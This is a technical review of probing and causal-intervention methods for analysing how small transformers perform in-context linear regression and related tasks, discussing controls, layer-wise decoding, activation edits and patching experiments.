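*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) describes probes that failed to transfer to longer or deeper sequences even though the network still worked. The probes read each position's nesting depth and the distance between pairs of brackets in the nesting from small transformers that predicted closing brackets. On the longer or deeper sequences, the probes' predictions still correlated positively with the true values, but their R^2 was negative. The transformers' accuracy on distant bracket pairs stayed at 99.4% or above.

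If all the regression inputs doubled in size, a moment-vector probe's readings after 40 examples would still have a correlation of 0.94 with w, but its R^2 would be −7.1. The results should therefore include both a probe's correlation and its R^2 on new prompts, since the correlation alone would hide this failure.

A raw score can also fall because the new prompts contain less information. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. To weight the studies correctly, the transformer had to infer how much their true effects differed. On prompts where sampling error dominated, the R^2 of a probe for the total weight fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe's share of the headroom rose from 78% to 82%. The gain from conditional probing also roughly halved, from 0.58 to 0.31, but not after Garg divided it by the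 headroom.

Garg concludes that the data became less informative and that the representation did not get worse. That is convincing for the probed quantity, but the transformer's predictions also got worse relative to an ideal estimator that was given how much the effects differed. The transformer's error was initially within 3% of that estimator's, then rose to between 2.1 and 2.6 times as large. Some of the gap could come from the missing information, but the later layers may also have used the probed quantity badly.

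The same correction applies to regression with noisier labels. A probe's R^2 for w has to fall because the examples determine w less precisely. Ridge weights computed with the penalty that suits the training noise are a better target for this test, since a transformer trained at only one noise level may still shrink its estimates as much as it did in training.

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, test part of the network, rather than a probe, on a new distribution. They trained transformers on prompts whose labels were linear in a fixed nonlinear function of the input. They then fed plain linear regression prompts to the upper layers alone, through a newly trained embedding layer, and found that these layers were nearly optimal. This result supports the claim that the upper layers do regression, and it doesn't depend on how well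 any probe transfers.

### A minimum set of controls

Researchers can run most of these checks on generated prompts at little cost. Which ones they need depends on what they want to claim.

| Claim | Minimum control | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden states hold more about w than the moment vector | Same type of probe on X^T y, and partial R^2, with n close to d | The probe reads a sum of inputs times labels |
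| Training made w decodable | Untrained network with the same architecture | Random mixing of tokens is enough |
| Learning from the prompt made w decodable | Model trained on one fixed w, probed with random w | Any trained transformer would do |
| The network, not an MLP probe, solved for the weights | Linear probe, or a rotated target of equal difficulty | The probe inverts X^T X itself |
| The probe reads the prompt's content, not its length | Targets shuffled among prompts of the same length | The probe counts examples |
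| The hidden states hold an estimate of w on other inputs too | Frozen probe on new covariances, with the transformer's own error | The target only correlates with w on the training distribution |

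## Decoding layer by layer: inputs, representations and predictions

The 2022 probes decoded the moment vector at an earlier layer than the least-squares weights, and this order was better evidence about the model's algorithm than either probe's score alone. Later studies track a quantity through every layer. Most of them probe for inputs, functions of inputs and predictions instead of a weight vector, which several candidate algorithms never compute explicitly.

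A probe score that improves with depth doesn't by itself show that a transformer is running a regression algorithm. Alain and Bengio found that classes became steadily easier to separate with each layer in image classifiers, which don't perform regression. Tracking a quantity through the layers can still rule out some algorithms, because algorithms differ in which quantities improve, in what order and how quickly.

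### Pairing inputs with labels

Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict the next state of a simulated system. Each state s_t is a vector of ten numbers, and the next state is W s_t plus noise, where W is a random orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection). Every sequence has a new W, so the model has to estimate it from the earlier states. This is still regression, but each pair of consecutive states is an example, so each state is the label of one example and the input of the next.

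The weight-free form of gradient descent needs an input and its label in the same token. When each token holds only one state, a network using this method would have to create the pairs first. The researchers looked for these pairs in a standard transformer with seven softmax attention layers. A linear probe on the first layer's output at the 50th state recovered the 49th state almost perfectly, but its error rose quickly for earlier states. The first layer's attention scores, averaged over 2,048 sequences, were high for the current and previous tokens and zero for all others.

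The steep rise in error suggests that the layer isn't simply averaging all the earlier states, since an average would retain the 48th as strongly as the 49th. The window was wider for sequences in which the model saw only part of each state and couldn't predict the next observation from a single one. For example, if a state has 12 numbers and the model sees four at a time, it needs at least three consecutive observations. In networks trained on such sequences, the probe's error was low for each of the four preceding observations.

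The researchers replaced one softmax attention layer at a time with a linear attention layer trained to imitate it. When the states had enough dimensions, replacing any layer except the first hardly changed the loss. This is consistent with the first layer copying tokens, which requires the sharp selection that softmax provides, and the later layers summing products as the constructions do.

The pairing also predicts a specific mistake on ordinary regression prompts. Given x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2 and so on, a network trained on these sequences should pair each input with its label, but also each label with the next, unrelated input. A prompt with n examples would then give n correct pairs and n − 1 false ones. The trained networks did learn from such prompts, but less well than proper regression would allow, and their error rose briefly before it fell. Least squares fitted to the same mixture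 of correct and false pairs showed a similar rise and fall. Fine-tuning a single separator token, placed between the examples, improved the networks considerably. These results support the pairing more strongly than the probe alone, because they concern the networks' predictions and not just their hidden states.

### Two quantities that improve together

Once the pairs exist, the later layers have to solve the regression. Von Oswald and colleagues probed every layer for the next state, which the network must predict, and for the preconditioned input, with the current state as the input and the earlier states as the examples. They computed the preconditioned input with a six-step approximation instead of the exact inverse matrix. They fitted a separate linear probe for every layer and sequence length, so their results can't show whether layers or sequence lengths share a common code.

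The first experiments used six-layer linear-attention networks that received the pairs already assembled. By the sign-reversal argument, a linear probe for W would have failed here. A linear probe can read the next state and the preconditioned input because both change sign when the states do. The probes for both improved with depth and sequence length, and the seven-layer softmax transformers showed the same pattern.

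The improvement with sequence length needs a baseline, because a probe could simply read the raw input. Take ordinary regression with standard normal inputs and no ridge penalty. The R^2 of the best linear readout of the preconditioned input from the raw input is

(n − d)(n − d − 3) / ((n − 1)(n − d − 1)),

where n is the number of examples and d the dimension. In ten dimensions, this is 0.41 after 20 examples and 0.77 after 50, so the score would rise with n even in a network that did no preconditioning.

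The preconditioning result is more convincing for sequences of rotating states than the same curve would be in standard regression. An orthogonal matrix splits the state into parts that each rotate in their own plane and keep their length, apart from the effect of noise. If one part has length 2 and another has length 1, the second-moment matrix stays about four times as large in the first plane as in the second, however long the sequence is. Preconditioning divides by this matrix, so the first part ends up half as long as the second. Which parts are long changes from sequence to sequence, so no fixed linear map of the raw state can make this correction every time.

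As a control, the researchers trained networks on sequences that all shared one W, so these networks had no reason to estimate W from the sequence. They predicted far better than the optimization methods did, even early in the sequence. Probes for the preconditioned input did worse overall on these networks and barely improved with depth. Every network receives the states needed to compute the preconditioned input, but the preconditioned input became easier to decode from layer to layer only in the networks that had to learn from the sequence. Like the control model of 2022, though, this control can't distinguish one regression algorithm from another.

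Neither construction alone predicts both improvements. In the construction that preconditions the inputs first, the labels enter only in the last layer, so the next state should be almost impossible to decode before then. Replacing W with −W while keeping the current state fixed flips the sign of every other earlier state. This leaves the second-moment matrix and the preconditioned input unchanged but reverses the next state. Since W and −W are equally likely, the average next state for any given preconditioned input is zero. In the trained networks, however, predictions improved gradually. Plain gradient descent in attention layers would explain that, but it would not change the inputs. The researchers conclude that the networks learned a hybrid of the two constructions, like GD++.

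### Speed as evidence

A hybrid should also be fast, so von Oswald and colleagues compared their transformers with a hard-coded solver based on the construction that preconditions the inputs first. The solver makes its corrections by Chebyshev iteration, an accelerated method that uses a different step size each time and adds a multiple of the previous change. They chose the solver's settings to maximize its accuracy, without fitting them to the transformers' behaviour. The prediction error of three-layer and seven-layer softmax transformers fell with sequence length almost exactly as it did for three and seven steps of the solver.

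The close match is better evidence because it involved no fitting. However, it concerns only the final predictions, and the gradual improvement of the next-state probe shows that the transformers don't reach them in the solver's order. The number of layers doesn't quite match the number of steps either. The transformers use their first layer to pair the states, which leaves six layers for seven steps. Each remaining layer may do slightly more than one step, perhaps with the help of the feed-forward networks.

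Convergence speed can rule out some candidate methods. Suppose the eigenvalues of X^T X lie between 1 and 10. The table gives the largest share of the initial error that each method, with its best fixed settings, can leave in any direction.

| Method | After 3 steps | After 6 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 55% | 30% |
| Chebyshev iteration | 27% | 4% |
| Newton's iteration | 20% | 0.0003% |

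A network whose error fell to 4% in six layers would be improving too fast for plain gradient descent at one step per layer. A three-layer network would be little help in choosing between the other two methods. With six layers, the two methods differ clearly in theory, but a probe would have to resolve very small errors to detect the difference, and trained transformers usually stop improving well before their errors get that small. Noise in the data also hides small differences.

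The shape of the error curve across layers is more robust evidence than a match between layers and steps, because a layer might do two steps or half a step. On a logarithmic scale, the error of gradient descent falls in roughly a straight line with depth, however many steps each layer does, and so does that of Chebyshev iteration after its early steps. Newton's iteration squares the remaining error at every step, so its curve bends downwards. But a network can also do different amounts of work in different layers, so even the shape would identify a family of methods at best.

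The seven-layer network is harder to interpret than the six-layer linear one, whose parameters provide some evidence independent of the probes. The researchers replaced the 3,200 parameters of each attention head in the linear network with 16 and lost almost no accuracy, so the network runs some simple algorithm. They turned to probes because they found the resulting formula too convoluted to connect exactly to their construction.

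### Computing a representation, then the regression

Decoding accuracy that levels off or falls at a particular layer can be more informative than accuracy that rises steadily. Such a change should appear in the task from Guo and colleagues, where the labels are linear in a fixed nonlinear function Φ of the input. Φ is a small neural network, and only the weights w change between prompts. The best predictor computes Φ for every input and then runs ridge regression on the results. A transformer can learn Φ during training and store it in its parameters, but it has to estimate w from the prompt.

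The inputs had 20 dimensions, each prompt contained 41 examples, and the transformers had 12 layers. Their errors were close to those of the ideal ridge predictor for Φ of various depths and sizes and at various noise levels. The researchers then fitted linear probes for Φ(x) at the x-tokens and y-tokens, and for the ideal prediction at the x-tokens. Unlike the probes for the simulated systems, each probe covered all prompt positions at once, so it also tested whether the positions shared a code.

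Probe error for Φ(x) fell through the lower layers and rose through the upper ones, while the error for the ideal prediction fell all the way to the last layer. In the x-tokens, Φ(x) became decodable between layers 1 and 5, later when Φ had more layers. In the y-tokens, it became decodable at layer 5 or 6, and less accurately. The clearest case was a transformer trained with a four-layer Φ. Φ(x) was decodable in its x-tokens at layer 5 and in its y-tokens at layer 6, and its predictions began to improve at layer 7. This order matches the researchers' construction, which computes Φ(x), copies it to the y-token, then solves the regression.

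The prediction probe should succeed at the last layer, because the network computes its output from that hidden state with a linear map, and the output is already close to ridge regression. The useful evidence is the layer at which the prediction starts to improve, relative to Φ(x). The rise in the probe's error for Φ(x) is harder to interpret, because the upper layers may have overwritten the representation or moved it into a form that a linear probe can't read.

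A second task tested the copying more precisely. The prompt was a sequence in which each vector depended on the previous three through a fixed Φ and a new linear map. To compute Φ at one token, the network has to bring in the two vectors before it. The researchers probed for the result of the matrix multiplication that follows, because a linear probe can't distinguish that result from the stored vectors themselves. They found the contribution of the previous vector at layer 3 and that of the one before it at layer 4. The network then needs the representation from one step earlier, which forms an example with the current vector as its label. This representation was decodable at the current token, but those from further back were not present. As in the simulated systems, the network kept little beyond what the regression needed at that token.

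### Running the upper layers on their own

The probes suggest a division of labour, but they can't show that the upper layers can do regression by themselves. To test this directly, Guo and colleagues fed plain regression prompts to the upper layers, an experiment they call pasting. They used a transformer trained with a three-layer Φ and cut it after layer 4, where the probe for Φ(x) suggested that the representation was complete.

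The upper layers take hidden states in the format that the lower layers produce, so the experiment needs a trainable embedding in front of them. The researchers tried three versions. The first was a linear map applied to each token separately. The second also copied each input into its label's token, as the construction does. The third was a one-layer transformer.

The upper layers came close to optimal only when the embedding was a one-layer transformer. The two linear embeddings gave reasonable but clearly worse results, and the version with the copied input did slightly better than the one without. The main concern is that the embedding itself did the regression, so the researchers trained a one-layer transformer alone on the same task. Its error was 1.01, about what a model would get by ignoring the examples. This is expected, because each input and its label are in different tokens,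 and a single attention layer can't both combine them and use the pair to predict another label.

The experiment fits the probe results closely, because the removed layers seemed, among other things, to pair each input with its label. It does not identify the upper layers' algorithm, since gradient descent, Newton's iteration or another method could give the same result. A useful further control would be to put the same trainable embedding in front of eight untrained upper layers, which would measure how much of the result an embedding can get without trained layers above it.

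### Testing a formula on one activation

In a very small network, researchers can dispense with probes for weights and check whether an activation follows a formula. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* did this with its linear-attention network, which has two layers and hidden states of four numbers. The network has to output the least-squares prediction at a new input u:

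ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the inputs and labels, V is the variance of the inputs, and C is their covariance with the labels.

The activation that nearly reproduced the least-squares line on its own is one number in the last token's final hidden state. The paper regressed it on ȳ, u − x̄ and (C/V)(u − x̄) over 1,000 new prompts, and the fitted combination had a correlation of 0.995 with the activation. The coefficients were −0.244 for ȳ, −0.225 for the slope term (C/V)(u − x̄), and almost zero for u − x̄ alone. In the exact formula, ȳ and the slope term have equal coefficients, and a later weight can correct the shared negative sign.

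A probe usually predicts a quantity from a combination of activations, and it can succeed even if that quantity accounts for a tiny part of the hidden state. Here, the formula predicts the activation instead, so a high score means that the formula accounts for nearly all of the activation's variation. However, researchers need to know in advance which activation to test and which terms to include.

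The high correlation is limited evidence that the activation holds the full least-squares prediction, because with 50 standard normal inputs V is usually close to 1 and dividing by it makes little difference. In this set-up, the least-squares prediction has a correlation of about 0.990 with ȳ + C(u − x̄), which omits the division. Its absolute correlation with the activation was only slightly higher, at 0.994. Even after the best rescaling, the activation alone would have a squared error of about 0.024, compared with 0.00072 for the whole network, so the other activations must make most of the final correction.

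In the paper's construction, the division by V is done by layer normalization, which divides a hidden state by its own standard deviation. There was evidence of this in the network that the paper analysed, where the reciprocal of that standard deviation had a correlation of 0.91 with 1/V across prompts.

*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* applied a similar test to a network whose attention ignores the final input when it gathers statistics from the examples. It regressed the whole output on nine terms and a constant, which it likened to a linear probe, and obtained an R^2 of 0.99997. The coefficients of the three terms in the least-squares formula were within 0.3% of their exact values, and the others were below 0.02 in absolute value.

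This fit would not distinguish the closed formula from a good approximation. In the paper, four steps of gradient descent on the slope, with the best step size tried, had an average squared error of 0.000061, against 0.000058 for the network. The variance of the predictions is about 2, so those four steps would also have an R^2 of about 0.99997 with the formula. One reason to doubt that the network takes four steps is that it has only two layers, while the first paper's construction for two steps uses three, though a more compact construction might be possible. The stronger evidence is again the layer normalization, where the correlation with 1/V was 0.97.

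The paper split the output into the part that came from the last token and the part that came from the other tokens. In the regression, the term ȳ/V, which isn't in the least-squares formula, had a coefficient of 0.72 in the first part and −0.72 in the second, so the two contributions cancel in the output. A researcher who examined only the last token might conclude that the network needs ȳ/V. The R^2 of 0.957 for the second part also deserves some caution, because the paper chose the extra terms in that fit partly to raise the score.

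Both papers analysed only one of ten training runs in detail, and the runs varied considerably. Among the networks without the mask, the correlation between layer normalization and 1/V was above 0.9 in only two. It was 0.51 in the most accurate network and 0.10 in another whose error was almost the same as the analysed network's. An intermediate found in one trained network may therefore be absent from another with the same architecture and task, even if the two predict equally well.

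## Testing whether the model uses the weight vector it encodes

A probe can decode the weight vector w from a network that doesn't use it to make predictions. For example, the network could form an estimate of w at the y-tokens but compute its predictions from the preconditioned input and the labels. Intervening on the encoded w can show whether the predictions depend on it.

### The edit

Suppose a linear probe decodes w = (2, −1) from a hidden state, and the experimenter edits the state so that the probe decodes w' = (1, 1) instead. If the network multiplies the encoded vector by the new input x, its output should change by (w' − w) · x. At x = (3, 1), this is (−1, 2) · (3, 1) = −1, so the output should fall from 5 to 4. If it stays at 5, the prediction doesn't depend on this encoding of w.

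Repeating the edit with other inputs strengthens the test. At (0, 1), the output should rise from −1 to 1. At (2, 1), the output should not change, because both weight vectors predict 3. An edit that merely damaged the network would be very unlikely to produce all three results.

Many different edits would change the probe's reading from w to w', and the smallest one disturbs the rest of the hidden state least. If the probe computes A h + b from the hidden state h, the smallest edit is

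Δh = A^T (A A^T)^-1 (w' − w).

Suppose a hidden state has three numbers, and the probe estimates the first weight as the sum of the first and third numbers and the second weight as the second number. The smallest edit that changes these estimates by (−1, 2) adds (−0.5, 2, −0.5) to the hidden state.

The smallest edit may differ from the change that new weights would produce in the hidden state. Suppose the first number is the first weight plus some unrelated quantity s, and the third number is −s, so s cancels when the probe adds them. If two prompts differ only in their weights, by (−1, 2), their hidden states differ by (−1, 2, 0). The smallest edit also raises s by 0.5, and if later layers use s for something else, the output could change for reasons unrelated to w. Fitting the hidden state as a linear function of w and editing along the fitted directions would instead give (−1, 2, 0) here.

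Researchers can plot the observed change in output against the expected change across many prompts, inputs and target vectors, then fit a line. The table gives the slope for four kinds of network with four-dimensional inputs and no noise.

| What the network does | Slope after 8 examples | Slope after 40 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts from the edited w | 1 | 1 |
| Averages two copies of w, only one of them edited | 0.5 | 0.5 |
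| Predicts from something else | 0 | 0 |
| Stores the moment vector and corrects for overlapping inputs later | 4.3 | 1.3 |

The network in the last row has no w to edit, but a probe can still decode w roughly by dividing the moment vector by n + d + 1, which is 13 after eight examples. Raising the probe's reading by 1 therefore raises the moment vector by 13. The later layers multiply by the inverse of X^T X, which averages 1/(n − d − 1) times the identity, or a third of it here, so the output moves 13/3 times as far as expected. A slope well above 1 that falls as the prompt gets longer would be a sign that the network stores the moment vector instead of w. (A ridge penalty on the probe also pushes the slope above 1, but usually by much less.)

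### Where to edit, and what to compare with

The edit has to come before the network multiplies w by x. After the last layer, the output is a fixed linear function of the hidden state, so an edit changes the output by the same amount for every x. The correct change depends on x, so an edit made there can't pass the test even if the network uses w. An edit made too early can also fail, because later layers may recompute the estimate of w from the examples and overwrite the edit.

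The choice of which token to edit matters just as much. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined a three-layer regression transformer in which one second-layer attention head at each x-token attended mainly to the y-token just before it, so that y-token is the natural place to edit. Other networks may spread their attention more widely. With 40 noiseless examples in four dimensions, all 37 y-tokens from the fourth onwards could hold the exact w. If the final x-token averaged them equally, editing only the last one would move the output in the example from 5 to 4.97, which could be mistaken for no effect. Researchers should therefore also try editing all the y-tokens at once.

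*PatchLens* (2026) describes a related method, activation patching, in which researchers copy a hidden state from one run into another. It treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information is elsewhere, and notes that experiments usually sweep over layers, positions and pairs of prompts. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows why sweeping over layers is necessary. In a vision transformer trained to count objects, one patch changed the predicted count as expected only in the final layers, so testing it at a single earlier layer would have missed the effect.

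A positive result needs controls too, because almost any large enough edit will change the output. A common control is a random edit of the same size. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) used random directions in 2,048-dimensional hidden states, where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) made its random directions exactly perpendicular to the probe's direction and drew a new one for each example. Regression researchers should do the same, since their hidden states can have 64 dimensions or fewer. In 64 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.125 with the probe's direction, so a random edit would include a noticeable part of the edit being tested.

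*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows why such a control is needed. It tried seven ways of choosing a direction that would make a language model answer correctly more often. All seven changed the outputs, but none consistently raised the success rate. A direction that had improved the model's reward during training did no better than a random one on 12 new tasks, although a test this small could miss a modest effect.

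Random directions are a weak baseline, however. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) also compares against directions that matter for other tasks, rescaled to the same size. In regression, the equivalent would be editing along a direction that encodes something else the network needs, such as the average label.

The edited state should also resemble states the network normally produces. Drawing w' from the training distribution helps, but researchers also need to check the state itself, for instance by measuring how many standard deviations the edit moves it along each principal direction. In the earlier example of an unpenalized probe, the edit moved the state 99 standard deviations along the irrelevant direction. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* also tests its directions using edits the same size as the changes that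 occur naturally between prompts.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists the main risks of patching, two of which are hard to remove with controls. An edit can change correlated variables together, so its effect is attributed to the wrong one. Several circuits can also produce the same behaviour, so editing one has little effect.

### Twenty-five transformers and one scalar weight

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the closest published test on in-context regression, using a scalar weight w. They drew w and the inputs from the range −0.75 to 0.75, set y = wx with no noise, and generated 5,000 sequences with 65 inputs each. They trained 25 transformers with one to five layers and hidden sizes of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Each had one attention head and no layer normalization.

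The researchers first looked for w with what they call a Taylor probe. A linear probe would miss w if the network stored w² instead, because w is as likely to be negative as positive and is therefore uncorrelated with its square. The Taylor probe searches for a combination a_1 w + a_2 w² + … + a_n w^n that a linear map of the hidden state can predict. They fitted the coefficients and the linear map together using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the most strongly correlated combinations of two sets of variables.

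The smaller models often had no decodable w, while the larger ones usually encoded it linearly. Powers above w² added little. Three models showed signs of a quadratic encoding, with no obvious pattern in their sizes. The probe's success is a weaker result for these three, because w² gives the magnitude of w but not its sign, and predicting wx requires both.

In one dimension, it is also hard to tell w from the moment vector, which reduces to the sum of the products x_i y_i. With these uniform inputs, that sum alone would give a linear probe an R^2 of n/(n + 0.8) for w after n examples, which is 0.93 at ten examples and averages about 0.95 over 1 to 64 examples. Even a near-perfect score in this experiment is therefore weak evidence that a network has divided by the sum of the squared inputs.

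Kantamneni and colleagues then fitted reverse probes, which predict the hidden state from w and w². The R² of these probes, the share of the hidden state's variance that w explains, was often large. They regard this as weak causal evidence, since it would be surprising if so much of the hidden state encoded w but the model didn't use it.

A reverse probe gives the expected hidden state for any chosen w, so it can also be used to edit that state. The researchers tried to make each model act as if w were 0.5 on every sequence, then divided each output by its input to get the weight the model seemed to be using. The edit worked in four of the 25 models, partly worked in five and failed in 16. In models with a quadratic encoding, some outputs implied a weight of 0.5 and others −0.5, as expected if the network stores the square, 0.25, and gets the sign from elsewhere.

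Some of the 16 failures were presumably small models with no decodable w to edit, so the failures don't show that 16 models encoded w and ignored it. The successes would also be more convincing with several target values. When the target is always 0.5, a fixed hidden state that happens to produce a slope of 0.5 would pass, whatever it encodes.

### Do the criteria work in both directions?

From these experiments, Kantamneni and colleagues drew up four criteria for deciding whether a transformer uses a method with a particular intermediate:

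1. If the model uses the method, its hidden states encode the intermediate.
2. If the model uses the method, models that encode the intermediate better also perform better.
3. If and only if the model uses the method, the intermediate explains almost all the variance of some hidden state.
4. If and only if the model uses the method, editing the intermediate changes the output predictably.

They call the first two correlational, the third weakly causal and the fourth strongly causal. The "if and only if" in the last two is too strong.

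A network can use w even if w explains little of any hidden state's variance. For example, just before the network multiplies w and x, an x-token might naturally hold both in equal measure, so w would explain only half of its variance. A state can also consist almost entirely of w without the network using it, if no later layer reads that token.

Criterion 4 is much better but has similar problems. If a network keeps several copies of w, editing one of them may do little, although the network uses w. An edit can also succeed when the network doesn't use w. Imagine a scalar network that stores the sum of x_i y_i and divides by the sum of x_i² only at the end. A reverse probe for w = 0.5 would write in the average value of that stored sum for such prompts. After 64 examples, the sum of x_i² typically differs from its average by only about 11%, so the outputs would imply weights clustered around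 0.5. The edit would look successful, but the intermediate is the moment vector. (With several dimensions and a prompt of moderate length, the slopes in the table above would expose this.)

The paper's main experiment is also evidence against the criteria. The task was to predict the next position and velocity of a mass on a spring, and the researchers considered three methods. The exact one multiplies the current state by e^(AΔt), where A is a 2×2 matrix that depends on the spring and Δt is the time step. The other two are approximations, one with the intermediate AΔt and the other with the intermediate (AΔt)³ for the term the researchers tested.

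| Criterion | AΔt | (AΔt)³ | e^(AΔt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Best R^2 for decoding the intermediate | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 2. Correlation between encoding and performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 3. Largest share of a hidden state's variance explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| 4. Share of models in which the edited states beat guessing | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the transformers use only the exact method. To support this, they generated artificial hidden states from e^(AΔt) alone, and the other two intermediates scored about as well on criteria 1 and 3 as they had in the real models. The three matrices depend on the same underlying numbers, so encoding one partly encodes the others. But if the transformers use only the exact method, then hidden states built from an intermediate the model doesn't use still beat guessing in 44% of the models. Comparing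 the candidates was more informative than checking whether any one of them succeeded, because edits based on e^(AΔt) worked an order of magnitude better.

The researchers acknowledge that the transformer could use other methods alongside the exact one. Their results were also much weaker for a damped spring, which gradually loses energy. The three intermediates together explained less than a quarter of the variance of the hidden states, and one explanation the researchers give is that the transformer used a method they hadn't considered.

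### Intermediates that are present but not passed on

A more recent study found a clear case of intermediates that a probe can decode but that the output doesn't read. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained ten-layer transformers on base-digit extraction. Each prompt gives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and the model must return that digit of N written in base B. For example, 255 in base 16 has the digits 15 and 15, so the answer is 15 for position 0 or 1 and 0 for position 2. The formula is

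⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B,

which suggests an algorithm with clear stages: compute the power B^D, divide N by it, round down and take the remainder. Across three training runs, the models got 99.83% of held-out problems right.

The probe results supported this staged algorithm. At the token for the digit position, a linear probe decoded B^D with an R^2 of 1.00 at the first layer, and the quotient N/B^D with an R^2 of 0.96 two layers later. Probes decoded the final answer best at the last layer of the output tokens, with an R^2 of 0.94. Linear regression on the raw values of N, B and D reached only 0.25 for the power and 0.50 for the quotient, so the probes' accuracy did not come simply from correlations with the inputs.

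However, some intermediates were nearly as decodable before training as after it. At the digit-position token, training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained model's decoding score and a perfect score for the power, but at most about 33% of that gap for the quotient.

The researchers then tested what the output tokens received from the digit-position token by blocking the attention from the former to the latter. Accuracy fell to 73% when they blocked it in only the first two layers and to 32% when they blocked it in all ten, but stayed at 99.75% when they blocked it in only the last six. The second layer mattered most. It reads the digit-position token's state after only one layer, and the quotient is easiest to decode later than that.

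To find out what information this route carries, they ran a second prompt, the donor, and had the output tokens read the donor's digit-position token in place of the original at every layer. Each donor differed from the original prompt in only one of the three numbers, N, B or D (the requested digit position), and always had a different answer. When the donor differed in N or B, the model always gave the original answer, whereas the output should have changed if the route carried the quotient. When the donor differed in D, the output switched to the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. The route therefore carries the requested digit position and nothing that depends on N or B, even though the quotient can be decoded almost perfectly from the same token.

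Their result covers only one route, as they acknowledge. The model could still compute a power and a quotient at the output tokens from the three numbers. This is plausible because a search for a small set of attention connections sufficient for the task found mostly separate routes for N, B and D that met only at the output. The search kept about 20% of the candidate connections, which gave 93.4% accuracy.

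Donor prompts would work even better for regression, because researchers can change the inputs without changing w. Suppose the running prompt, with inputs (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), is paired with a donor that has the same w = (2, −1) but inputs (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, −1). The donor's labels are −1, 2 and 3, and its moment vector is (5, −4) instead of (3, −3). If the last y-token passes on w, swapping in the donor's version should leave the prediction at (3, 1) unchanged at 5. If it passes on the moment vector, and the network corrects for the original prompt's overlapping inputs elsewhere, the prediction should rise to 74/9, or about 8.2. This test doesn't use a probe, so a poor probe fit can't affect the result.

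### Bracket sequences

Sharma and colleagues found a similar gap between what a probe can decode and what the network uses. They studied two-layer transformers that have to match each closing bracket to the most recent unclosed opening bracket. In four harder versions of the task, a probe decoded nesting depth with an R^2 between 0.71 and 0.89, but removing the depth direction did not reduce accuracy.

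Removing the subspace from which a probe decoded the distance between brackets lowered accuracy less than removing a random subspace of the same size, which is unusual for this control. Removing two of the probe's directions from the 64-dimensional hidden states had no effect on accuracy over long distances, but removing two random directions lowered it by 0.20 on average. When eight directions were removed, the losses were 0.015 and 0.49, respectively. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy by 0.97, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 0.014.

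Sharma and colleagues conclude that the network relies on this attention connection and not on the decoded depth and distance, but an experiment in their appendix complicates that conclusion. When they removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys that determine attention, instead of from the hidden states, attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They think this means the attention mechanism probably does use the decoded geometry. They give no comparison with random subspaces for this test, which matters because removing random subspaces from the hidden states had been so damaging.

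The two results may differ because of where the edits were made. The probes read the output of the last layer. If the researchers removed the directions there, the edit came too late to change which bracket that layer attends to, so it did not test the routing. The same mistake is easy to make in regression, where w may be easiest to decode after the network has finished using it.

Their patching experiment has a related limitation, which they acknowledge. Copying the hidden state from a correct run into a corrupted one fully restored the right answer once the patch came after the second layer's attention. After that point, the output at the final token depends only on the copied state, so full recovery is guaranteed. Patching the whole state of the final x-token after a regression transformer's last attention layer would be just as uninformative.

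*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion about depth in a one-layer transformer. The task mixed several independent bracket sequences, and the model had to list every token that could legally come next. Removing one direction found by a depth probe reduced the share of fully correct sequences to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect. This share is very sensitive to errors at individual positions, since a model that is right 90% of the time at each position would get only about 7% of 25-token sequences entirely right. Accuracy per position fell less sharply.

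The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because their tasks require different information. In Singh's task, a closing bracket is legal exactly when the depth for its type is above zero, so depth determines the answer. In the task from Sharma and colleagues, the answer depends mainly on which bracket was opened last. Singh also passed the edited states only through the final readout, without rerunning the transformer, so the experiment shows that the readout uses depth but not whether any earlier computation does. The equivalent for regression would be to edit the encoded prediction at the last layer, which would almost certainly change the output without revealing anything about w.

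### Edits to a vector of weights

No published study appears to have used a probe for a multi-dimensional w to edit the decoded vector from w to w' in an ordinary regression transformer, then checked whether the output changes by (w' − w) · x. The closest experiments transplant whole hidden states.

Yang and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer with 64-dimensional hidden states on six-dimensional regression. Every prompt began with a placeholder token. After training, they copied the hidden state of a y-token from a prompt with examples into the placeholder's position in a new prompt that otherwise contained only a new input. The copied state was the network's only source of information about the weight vector w. The network predicted the new label with a squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing.

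This is good evidence that the y-token holds usable information about w, but much of that information could be very coarse. Yang and colleagues drew each w from one of six clusters, each centred on a weight vector with a single 1 and five 0s. A guessing error of 1.2 implies a standard deviation of about 1/4 for each coordinate within a cluster. (The paper gives a covariance of 1/4 times the identity, but that would put the guessing error at about 2.3.) With a standard deviation of 1/4, a state that identified only the cluster would reduce the error to about 0.375, achieving 87% of the improvement they found. The transplanted state does better, so it probably also contains some information about where w lies within the cluster, but the experiment is far from showing that it contains an accurate six-dimensional vector.

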